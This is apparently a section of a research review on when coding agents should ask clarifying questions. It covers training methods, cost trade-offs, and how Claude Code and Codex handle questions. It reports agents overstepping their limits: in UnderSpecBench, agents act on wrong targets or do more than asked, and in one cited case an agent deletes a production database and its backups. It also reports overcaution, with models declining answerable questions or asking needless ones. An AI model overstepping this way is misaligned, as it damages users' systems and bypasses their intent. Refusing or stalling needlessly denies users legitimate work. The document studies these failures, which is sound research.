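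The best choice of agent may depend on the user. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 89 recorded sessions with new agents and found that which of five models ranked first depended on how users stated and developed their wishes. When 16 users saw their own sessions replayed, 14 changed their ranking of the models.

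## Training models to ask

The agents described so far mostly ask because a prompt or a scaffold makes them. Training can instead teach a model to ask without special instructions, but it has to overcome the effects of ordinary training, most of which favours guessing.

### Why ordinary training favours guessing

Developers usually fine-tune a model for coding on pairs of a complete task and a correct program, adjusting the model to make the program a more likely reply to the task. These pairs include no cases where the right reply is a question. In *ClarifyCoder*, Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025) argue that models therefore learn to write code even when a request is incomplete.

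Reinforcement learning, which gives a model numerical rewards for its attempts, has a similar effect if the reward, like the coding benchmarks, gives no credit for asking a question. Even a guess that is right one time in ten then earns more on average than asking.

Training on human ratings can also favour guessing, because raters usually judge one reply at a time. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply contains code that also removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other is a question about the user's preferences. A model that scored helpfulness rated the code higher because it looked more complete. A reward for correctness gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher only when the reward included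 the next few turns, in which the user answered and the model wrote the right code.

### Fine-tuning on examples of questions

Wu and colleagues built ClarifyCoder by fine-tuning DeepSeek Coder on defective requests paired with clarifying replies. To create the training data, they had Google's Gemini rewrite the 10,000 problems in APPS to make them ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent, and then write questions about the defects. This produced 29,896 pairs.

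They tested two versions on HumanEvalComm, after rewording some of its problems to make the defects clearer. One version learned to predict both the request and the question, and the other only the question.

| Measure | DeepSeek Coder | Request and question | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication rate, defective requests | 24.1% | 57.4% | 63.6% |
| Good question rate, defective requests | 21.3% | 47.7% | 51.9% |
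| Pass@1, defective requests | 42.0% | 35.3% | 29.4% |
| Pass@1, complete requests | 73.6% | 73.0% | 74.9% |

The ClarifyCoder paper's conclusion that the model keeps its coding ability holds only for complete requests. On defective requests, ClarifyCoder asked questions more than twice as often as DeepSeek Coder and solved fewer problems. The drop in problems solved was largest for inconsistent requests. DeepSeek Coder asked questions on about 2% of them and solved 67%, while the question-only version asked on about 49% and solved 36%. On incomplete requests, both solved 32%.

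One likely reason is that the training examples end with the question, with no answer and no program based on one, so the model learned to ask but got no practice in using the answers. The evaluator may also have helped the original model, since in Wu and Fard's audit it often gave DeepSeek Coder the missing fact without being asked for it.

The study involved no real users. On complete requests, the researchers checked only the code and did not measure how often the model asked needless questions. The model may well ask many, because the versions in the table were trained only on defective requests. When 80% of the training examples were complete tasks, the communication rate on defective requests was 43% instead of 57%.

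*Curiosity by Design* (2025) uses a separate classifier to detect underspecified requests. A small model, fine-tuned on 9,969 synthetic examples, writes a clarifying question only for those requests.

### Learning from better and worse conversations

Fine-tuning on examples shows a model what to do but not what to avoid. Preference learning uses pairs of replies, one better and one worse. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

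loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(b) / π₀(b)) − log(π(w) / π₀(w))]).

Here π(b) and π(w) are the probabilities that the model gives to the better and the worse reply, and π₀ gives the same probabilities before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β limits how far the model moves away from those original probabilities. The loss falls as the better reply becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

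Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, apply this to whole conversations in a method called action-based contrastive self-training:

1. Each turn in the training conversations has a correct action, either to clarify or to answer. The recorded reply is the better one, and a large model writes a worse one that takes the opposite action.
2. The model in training writes its own reply. If it takes the wrong action, its reply becomes the worse one in the pair.
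3. If it takes the right action, the conversation continues, with a simulated user answering any questions, until the model gives a final answer. If that answer is correct, the whole conversation becomes the better example. If not, it becomes the worse one.
4. DPO updates the model, and the process repeats.

In one of their tests, the model writes SQL database queries. Half of the requests are ambiguous and half are clear, so a model that always asks chooses the right action only half the time. The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning of the same 7-billion-parameter model.

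| Training conversations | Right action, fine-tuning | Right action, contrastive | Correct query, fine-tuning | Correct query, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77.4% | 80.8% | 21.9% | 43.6% |
| 100 | 97.2% | 99.2% | 43.3% | 48.0% |
| 250 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 51.0% | 52.3% |

The method doubled the share of correct queries with few examples, but its advantage had almost disappeared by 250 conversations. Both methods learned to tell ambiguous requests from clear ones almost perfectly. This was probably easy because Chen and colleagues created the ambiguous requests by systematically altering clear ones. Still, the result shows that a model can learn when not to ask if its training includes clear requests.

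Step 3 also gives the model the practice that ClarifyCoder lacked. On a separate set of questions about financial tables, leaving out the simulated continuation lowered the score for post-clarification answers from 57.2 to 50.1. These tests used only simulated users.

### Rewarding questions about the facts that matter

Neither method takes into account that some missing facts matter more than others. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first estimated which facts a coding agent needs most, then trained a model to ask for them.

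They used reviewers' notes on 112 badly underspecified SWE-bench issues to sort the missing information into six categories. GPT-5 then rewrote each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues in three ways, leaving out different categories each time. On 700 of these rewrites, a coding agent that couldn't ask questions resolved 23.7%, compared with 43.8% when it had the full issues.

To divide this loss among the categories, the researchers fitted a model that predicts success from the categories present in an issue. They then calculated each category's Shapley value, which is the change in the prediction when that category is added, averaged over the possible combinations of the others. The table shows the resulting weights and the share of questions that GPT-5 and the trained model, CLARITI, later asked about each category.

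| Missing information | Weight | GPT-5 | CLARITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version and environment | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

The weights are rough because their confidence intervals overlap. They also come from absolute values, so they measure how strongly a category moves the prediction but not whether it raises or lowers it. The paper also argues that the facts most often missing are not the most important ones, but its figures conflict. In the text, expected behaviour is missing from 65% of the 112 issues and error information from 33%, while the table of categories swaps these figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most important category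 and the one most often missing.

The obvious reward would be whether the coding agent succeeds after getting the answers. But that would require a run of up to 30 steps for every set of questions, and the result wouldn't show which question helped. CLARITI's reward instead averages four scores for a set of questions:

1. **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the short issue doesn't already answer.
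2. **Diversity:** the share that aren't near-copies of other questions, including questions about other issues.
3. **Answerability:** the share whose answers appear in the full issue.
4. **Relevance:** the average weight of the categories that the questions address.

A set of questions that fails one check scores zero and skips the rest. This order prevents some tricks, such as making questions look answerable by asking for facts that the issue already states, which the first check catches. The reward has no term for the number of questions, so an extra question lowers the reward only if it is worse than the others.

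The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on 3,000 examples from other repositories. They then trained it on 1,000 more issues with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several sets of questions for each issue and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the final test, each model sent its questions in one message, GPT-5 answered them using the full issue, and a separate coding agent then worked on the issue.

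| Source of questions | Issues resolved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuning only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full issue | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI closed 75% of the performance gap between asking no questions and having the full issue. It beat GPT-5 by three issues out of 250, which is effectively a tie, but it asked 41% fewer questions. Both had an answerability score of about 0.37, which suggests that GPT-5 got about 1.9 useful answers per issue and CLARITI about 1.1. CLARITI did as well with fewer useful answers, so it probably asked for more important facts.

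It's harder to explain why leaving out the answerability score removed nearly all the benefit. The paper concludes that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent. But GPT-5 nano's questions raised the resolve rate by 7 points, even though they were no more answerable than those of the version trained without that score (0.339 and 0.341). Repeating the training would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

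Every issue in the test lacked information, and no real users answered the questions. CLARITI asked nothing about one issue for which GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, but this doesn't establish that CLARITI would avoid asking questions about complete issues.

### Rewarding the result of the conversation

CLARITI asks once, before any coding. In a longer conversation, a reward that comes only at the end doesn't show which message helped. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a benchmark, ColBench. In its programming part, an agent gets a rough description of a Python function and can talk for up to ten rounds with a simulated user who can see the reference code. The reward is 1 if the final program passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

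SWEET-RL first trains a second model, the critic, on pairs of conversations about the same task, one more successful than the other. The critic has access to the reference code, so it can tell whether a question is about information the agent needs. At each turn, the agent writes 16 possible messages, the critic ranks them, and DPO trains the agent to favour messages in the top half over those in the bottom half. After training, the agent works without the critic.

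Llama-3.1-8B solved 6.9% of the test tasks without a conversation and 22.4% with one. Training raised its score with a conversation to 40.4%, the same as GPT-4o. Training with a critic that had no access to the reference code raised it to only 31.2%, less than the 34.4% from DPO on whole conversations without a critic. The user was always simulated, and every request lacked details. Training didn't penalize questions, so the agent had no incentive to stop asking before the tenth round.

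CollabLLM scores a reply without a critic, by simulating the next few turns several times and averaging the results. The score combines task success and a rating of how engaging the conversation is, minus a penalty for the amount of text. On coding problems, the average pass rate was 9.3% for the base model, 11.0% with a prompt that encouraged questions, and between 13% and 14% for the best trained versions.

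Wu and colleagues also gave ambiguous and clear reading-comprehension questions to a version trained on coding. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the base model, but it also asked about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. In their study with 201 real people, participants were more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time with a trained model than with the base model, but they were writing documents, not software.

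### Charging for each question

A simple reward that includes the user's effort is

R = S − c × n,

where S is 1 if the final program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, n is the number of questions, and c is the charge for each one. A question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than c. The table works this out for three kinds of request, with invented chances of success. The last two columns give the average reward without a question and with one.

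| Request | Success without a question | Success with one | Reward if c = 0.6 | Reward if c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential fact missing | 30% | 80% | 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.30 / 0.79 |
| Usual guess probably right | 75% | 80% | 0.75 / 0.20 | 0.75 / 0.79 |
| Complete | 90% | 92% | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.91 |

With a penalty of 0.6 per question, the agent never asks, even when it will probably fail without the answer. With a penalty of 0.01, it always asks, even when the request is complete, because an answer occasionally helps it avoid a bug. On complete requests, the user has to answer 50 questions for each extra success. Any penalty between 0.05 and 0.5 would make the agent ask only when an essential fact is missing. In practice, developers don't know in advance how much an answer will improve the agent's chance of success, and this changes as the model learns.

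Outside coding, *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model to decline unanswerable questions and ask for the missing information. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model declined far too many of them, and its accuracy on them fell sharply.

In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) automatically adjust the penalty for asking questions during training. The developer sets a budget, such as an average of 0.75 questions per task. After each batch of conversations, the penalty rises if the model asked more than that and falls if it asked less. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B this way on HumanEvalComm, twice for each budget below.

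| Budget | Questions per task | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | about 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.72 and 0.78 | about 75% and 76% |
| 1.0 | about 0.86 | 76.4% and 77.8% |

With a budget of 0.75, the model asked fewer questions than before training and wrote better code. With budgets of 0 and 0.25, it did worse than the untrained model, much like the silent agent in the example. With budgets of 1.5 and 2, the code improved even though the charge stayed near zero, so some of the gain came from reinforcement learning itself rather than from better questions. The users were simulated. HumanEvalComm also has no complete requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would use its budget on requests that need no question.

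A model can also fail to learn to ask questions because it asks too rarely for training to reinforce the habit. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) gave tool-using agents a small reward bonus for asking about missing information and found that they received it too rarely to learn from it. Fine-tuning on example questions first, as CLARITI's developers did, makes the model ask often enough for reinforcement learning to reward it. Even then, trained models that decide how many questions to ask tend to stop too early, according to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026).

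In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained agents with combined rewards for completing the task, requiring little effort from the user, and following the user's preferences about interaction. On tasks from SWE-bench and a web research benchmark, the agents scored on average 16.7 points higher than strong models, including GPT-5. The researchers used simulated users for training and later ran a study with real users.

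### Remembering a user's earlier answers

An agent can also ask fewer questions by remembering what the user said before. Someone who asks to "normalize" data might always mean converting it to z-scores, which measure distance from the average, rather than scaling it to a range from 0 to 1. An agent that remembered this preference would need to ask about it only once.

In *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (July 2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested whether records of a user's earlier sessions help models handle ambiguous coding requests. Each simulated user left out the same kinds of information every time. Twelve models received a request either alone or with the records of five earlier sessions with the same user, and could take up to eight turns. On average, the records raised the share of tasks solved in the first reply by 15.6 percentage points and the share solved by the end by 6.8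 points, and saved 0.81 turns per task. The records therefore mainly saved time, since the models could often get the same information by asking.

Much of the gain was unrelated to knowing the user. The table shows the share of tasks that three of the models solved in their first reply.

| Model | No records | Other users' records | Same user's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3% | 29.0% | 31.0% |
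| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3% | 15.7% | 17.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7% | 34.7% | 46.7% |

GPT-5.5 gained almost as much from strangers' sessions as from the user's own, perhaps because solved examples from anyone showed it what sort of program the benchmark expected. Only GLM-5.2 gained much more from the user's own records. Xu and colleagues then had the model first check whether the records resolved the ambiguity in the current request. This raised first-reply success to 44.3% for GPT-5.5 and 51.3% for GLM-5.2. All the requests in these comparisons were ambiguous, so they didn't test whether old records can mislead a model when a request is already complete.

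The simulated users also never changed their minds. A real user might switch to a project that needs values between 0 and 1, and an agent that remembers "z-scores" would then write the wrong program without asking. Research on personal assistants suggests this is a serious risk. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), the setup best at tracking changed preferences still relied on an outdated one 25.7% of the time. For one user in *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a memory that looked up similar past records returned outdated food preferences, while one that kept an updated summary crossed them out. Assistants can also apply a current preference in the wrong setting. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found that those with file-based memory followed changes over time but carried preferences from a user's private life into work, or the reverse.

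*TransMem* (2026) stores each change of preference as a separate record, so an assistant can tell the current preference from the one it replaced. The paper recommends letting users inspect, correct and delete what the system remembers. A coding agent could also state the remembered choice when it delivers the program, for example that it used z-scores as in the last project. The user could then correct an outdated preference without answering a question each time.

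## What questions cost and when they pay

Rajput and Vogelstein penalized their model for each question, but the size of the penalty followed from a budget they chose. Setting the penalty for real users requires knowing how much each question burdens them. Model calls cost money, work may stop until the user replies, and each question takes some of the user's attention. Unnecessary questions also annoy them.

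### The price of model calls

Money is the easiest of these costs to measure and probably the smallest. Wu and Fard's runs with ChatGPT on HumanEvalComm cost less than $15 in total, or under 2 cents per problem. AgentCoder, which asked no questions, cost about $36, probably because its repeated testing and revision took more model calls than a round of questions.

In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 4 took 75 steps with questions and 65 without. It could send the user at most three messages, so most of the ten extra steps were presumably other work.

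In *SWE-Clar*, the average cost of a whole software project ranged from $0.10 for GLM-5.3 Flash to $11.03 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra passed the most projects and cost $5.39, less than either Claude model. These figures include the coding agent's questions and its programming but not the simulated client, so they are an upper limit on the cost of the agent's questions. Even $11.03 is less than 0.3% of the $4,000 or more that clients paid for each of the original jobs.

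A human client's time would probably cost more than the model. The agents asked roughly four or five questions per project. If the client's time were worth $60 an hour and each answer took three minutes (both numbers are invented), the answers would cost $12 to $15, more than the most expensive model's entire bill.

### Waiting, attention and annoyance

How long an agent waits for an answer depends mostly on whether the user is still there. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median Claude Code turn, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. With turns that short, most users were probably still at the keyboard. But by early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A user who expects a long run may leave, and if the agent stops with a question after five minutes, it does nothing until the user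 comes back.

The best evidence on users' attention comes from permission prompts, in which an agent asks whether it may run a command. They differ from clarifying questions, which are about what the user wants, but both interrupt the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

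The testers worked in an environment made for the study, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, but that doesn't explain why they did worse after many prompts. If the same happens with clarifying questions, each unnecessary one also makes the user less likely to think about the next. Users may be less likely to answer open questions without thinking, since they can't just click "yes".

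Users' settings suggest how annoying they find permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Those users also no longer see most of the prompts that matter.

### A rule for when to ask

An agent should ask a question when

p × f × L > c,

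where p is the chance that its guess is wrong, f is the chance that an answer fixes the mistake, L is the cost of the mistake, and c is the cost of asking. The left side is the average loss that the question prevents.

Suppose a shop owner wants a program that exports the shop's orders but doesn't say whether to include cancelled ones. Without asking, the agent would include them, with a 20% chance of being wrong. The owner would notice the mistake only when the monthly figures didn't add up, and finding and fixing it would take 60 minutes. Answering a question about cancelled orders would take the owner 3 minutes, and asking it would prevent the mistake 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the owner doesn't know the answer or the agent misapplies it. The numbers are illustrative.

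The question saves 0.2 × 0.8 × 60 = 9.6 minutes on average and takes 3 minutes, so the agent should ask. The table changes one or two of the numbers at a time.

| Situation | Average loss prevented | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 9.6 minutes | 3 minutes | Ask |
| The guess is wrong only 3% of the time | 1.4 minutes | 3 minutes | Guess |
| The mistake takes 5 minutes to fix | 0.8 minutes | 3 minutes | Guess |
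| The owner is away, and the delay costs 60 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 60 minutes | Guess |
| The owner is away, but a mistake costs 1,000 minutes | 160 minutes | 60 minutes | Ask |

With the original numbers, the agent should ask if its guess has more than a 6.25% chance of being wrong [3 ÷ (0.8 × 60)]. Okanagan's break-even point was high, at 82% defective requests, because its scoring counted an unnecessary question as a complete failure, which made c as large as L.

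The rule also favours sending questions together. Suppose the interruption takes 2 of the 3 minutes and answering takes 1. A question that saves 1.5 minutes isn't worth a separate interruption, but it is worth adding to a message the agent is already sending.

The hardest number to estimate is p, the probability that the agent's guess is wrong. An agent that takes a convention for granted, like the models that read "increment" as "add 1", estimates p as near zero and never asks, however serious the mistake would be. The rule for when to ask also ignores the chance that a wrong answer will replace a correct guess.

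### When a mistake can't be undone

The mistake in the last row of the table does so much damage that preventing it is worth a long wait. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* describes a 2026 case in which an agent working on a test environment for PocketOS reportedly deleted the company's production database and the backups. Even a tiny chance of a wrong guess justifies a question when the possible loss is that large.

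*Coding Agents Are Guessing* introduced UnderSpecBench in July 2026 to test whether agents behave this way. The benchmark has 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, modelled on documented incidents, security flaws and tool behaviour. Each task comes in 32 wordings, which vary in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how clearly they identify the target (four levels), and whether the action targets a contained system or a shared one, where a mistake would spread and be irreversible.

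A program then compares the system before and after the run. A run is a safe success if the agent changed what the user intended and nothing else. It counts as overstepping if the agent acted on a wrong target or did more than necessary. The agents worked without permission prompts, so only their own judgment could stop them.

| Agent and model | Safe success | Overstepped | Asked a question instead |
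|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

Every agent overstepped more often than it succeeded safely. The abstract reports that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but this counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

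The agents took some account of p but almost none of L. They asked more often when the target was less clear and a guess was therefore more likely to be wrong. But they acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones, although under the rule they should have asked far more often on shared systems. Part of the reason may be that only the wording differed between the two, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same setup both times.

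The agents also didn't take enough account of p, the chance of being wrong. When the target was clearest, they hit a wrong one in 9.6% of the runs in which they acted. When it was least clear, they still acted in about 60% of runs, and hit a wrong target in 75.1% of those. With a 75% chance of being wrong and an 80% chance that an answer helps, a question is worth asking if the mistake would be at least about 1.7 times as bad as having to ask.

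Asking more often doesn't help if the agent asks in the wrong cases. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, possibly because Codex makes it easier to ask. But it overstepped equally often in both, and its safe successes fell from 25.3% in OpenCode to 15.5% in Codex. The extra questions seem to have replaced actions that would have been safe.

These results come from small or older models in unattended runs, so they don't predict how often current agents cause damage. They do show that developers can't rely on an agent to become more careful when an instruction mentions a production system. A fixed rule to ask before every irreversible action might add few questions, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible. The agent or the software around it would still have to recognise those actions.

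### Cheaper ways to check a guess

Instead of asking, an agent can make an assumption and tell the user about it when it delivers the program. It can also present a plan for approval before it starts coding. Either way, the user can correct the assumption without answering a separate question.

The next table applies this to the shop's export program and gives the average minutes lost, including the owner's reading and answering time. The figures are again illustrative. They assume that reading a stated assumption takes half a minute, that the owner notices 80% of the wrong ones, and that a mistake caught on delivery takes 10 minutes to fix. They also assume that reading a plan takes 5 minutes and prevents as many mistakes as a question does.

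| Approach | Mistake that can be fixed | Mistake that costs 1,000 minutes and can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | 12.0 | 200 |
| Guess and state the assumption on delivery | 4.5 | 200.5 |
| Ask first | 5.4 | 43 |
| Present a plan first | 7.4 | 45 |

When a mistake is easy to fix, stating the assumption and continuing works slightly better than asking, because the user spends time on it only if the guess was wrong. This doesn't help when the action is irreversible, because the user discovers a wrong guess too late.

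A plan takes longer to read than one question, but it can cover many decisions at once, including some the agent never doubted. If the plan includes cancelled orders in the export, the owner can object even though the agent saw no need to ask. Users seem to read plans, since Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some rejections probably reflect a preference for another technical approach rather than a misunderstanding of the request.

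The agent can also deliver a draft and let the user correct it. Model calls are so cheap that the main drawback is the time the user spends trying the draft out. A draft can reveal requirements that the user hadn't thought of and so couldn't have given in answer to a question. But the agent may then keep the draft's wrong assumptions, as Laban and Hayashi's models did. For destructive actions, the draft can be a list of everything the agent is about to delete.

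### What Claude Code and Codex do

Claude Code has a tool for asking clarifying questions called AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the agent can send one to four questions at a time, each with two to four possible answers, and then pauses until the user responds. The wait has no time limit, but a developer can let the program shut down and resume later. Subagents, which handle parts of a task for the main agent, can't use the tool, so they can't ask the user directly about gaps they find.

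Clarifying questions are especially common in plan mode, where Claude Code reads the code and writes a plan but normally can't edit files until the user approves. Anthropic now discourages questions outside plan mode. In August 2026, it began making auto mode the default. In auto mode, a second model, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, this mode also nudges the agent to keep working without clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them.

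The checking model mainly catches seriously harmful mistakes. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, far more than the testers did. But it can't catch a misunderstanding about whether a shop owner wants cancelled orders in an export, so the user has to catch that later. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though this may partly reflect which users chose it.

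Some users want agents to ask more questions. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco complains that Claude Code kept going in directions Milco hadn't approved. When asked why, the agent produced what it described as part of its built-in instructions, which told it to proceed with reversible actions and stop only for destructive ones or real changes of scope. This is a single complaint, and the agent may not have reproduced its instructions accurately. Such a rule would prevent disasters but still allow many small misunderstandings.

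OpenAI's Codex is similarly supposed to ask questions while planning and make assumptions once the work starts. The *Codex Manual* recommends plan mode for complex or ambiguous tasks, because Codex then gathers context and asks clarifying questions before it writes code. Users with only a rough idea can also tell Codex to interview them. *Collaboration Style* (2026), an instruction file from Codex's open-source code, forbids questions in "execute" mode and tells the agent to state its assumptions in the final message. *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of that code, includes a change that limits the question tool to plan mode. OpenAI may have revised both rules since. If the limit applied when Trinh and colleagues tested Codex, it would help explain why Codex asked so few questions by default.

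The prompt in OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* tells the model not to end its turn with clarifying questions "unless truly blocked". OpenAI refined this prompt on internal tests that rewarded a bias for action, among other things, but according to the guide, more clarification may be desirable in actual use.

Codex and Claude Code both rely on decisions made in advance when they run unattended. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* describes how developers set a Codex run's permissions before it starts. Claude Code by default refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has already allowed it. These arrangements protect against unauthorised actions, but the agent still lacks any requirement the developer left out.

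### How often agents stop and users interrupt

In Anthropic's study of 500,000 interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table shows the most common reasons for stopping, as classified by Claude.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of its stops | Why users interrupted | Share of interruptions |
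|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get credentials or access | 12% | To do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

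About half of the stops were questions about what the user wanted, if choices between approaches count as such questions. A third were requests for test results, diagnostic information or access, which the agent often can't get by itself.

New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving each action in over 40% of their sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong. If 32% of interruptions add context or corrections regardless of experience, such interruptions occur in about 1.6% of new users' turns and 2.9% of experienced users' turns. A question might have prevented some of them, but others probably corrected ordinary programming errors.

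The study counts only interruptions while the agent is working, not objections users make after seeing the result, so it makes agents appear to raise problems more often than users do. In the recorded sessions that King and Flanigan cite, which include those later objections, users corrected agents far more often than agents asked for clarification.

Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The study didn't measure whether the answers improved the code. The sessions took place before auto mode became the default, so Claude Code may well ask fewer questions now.
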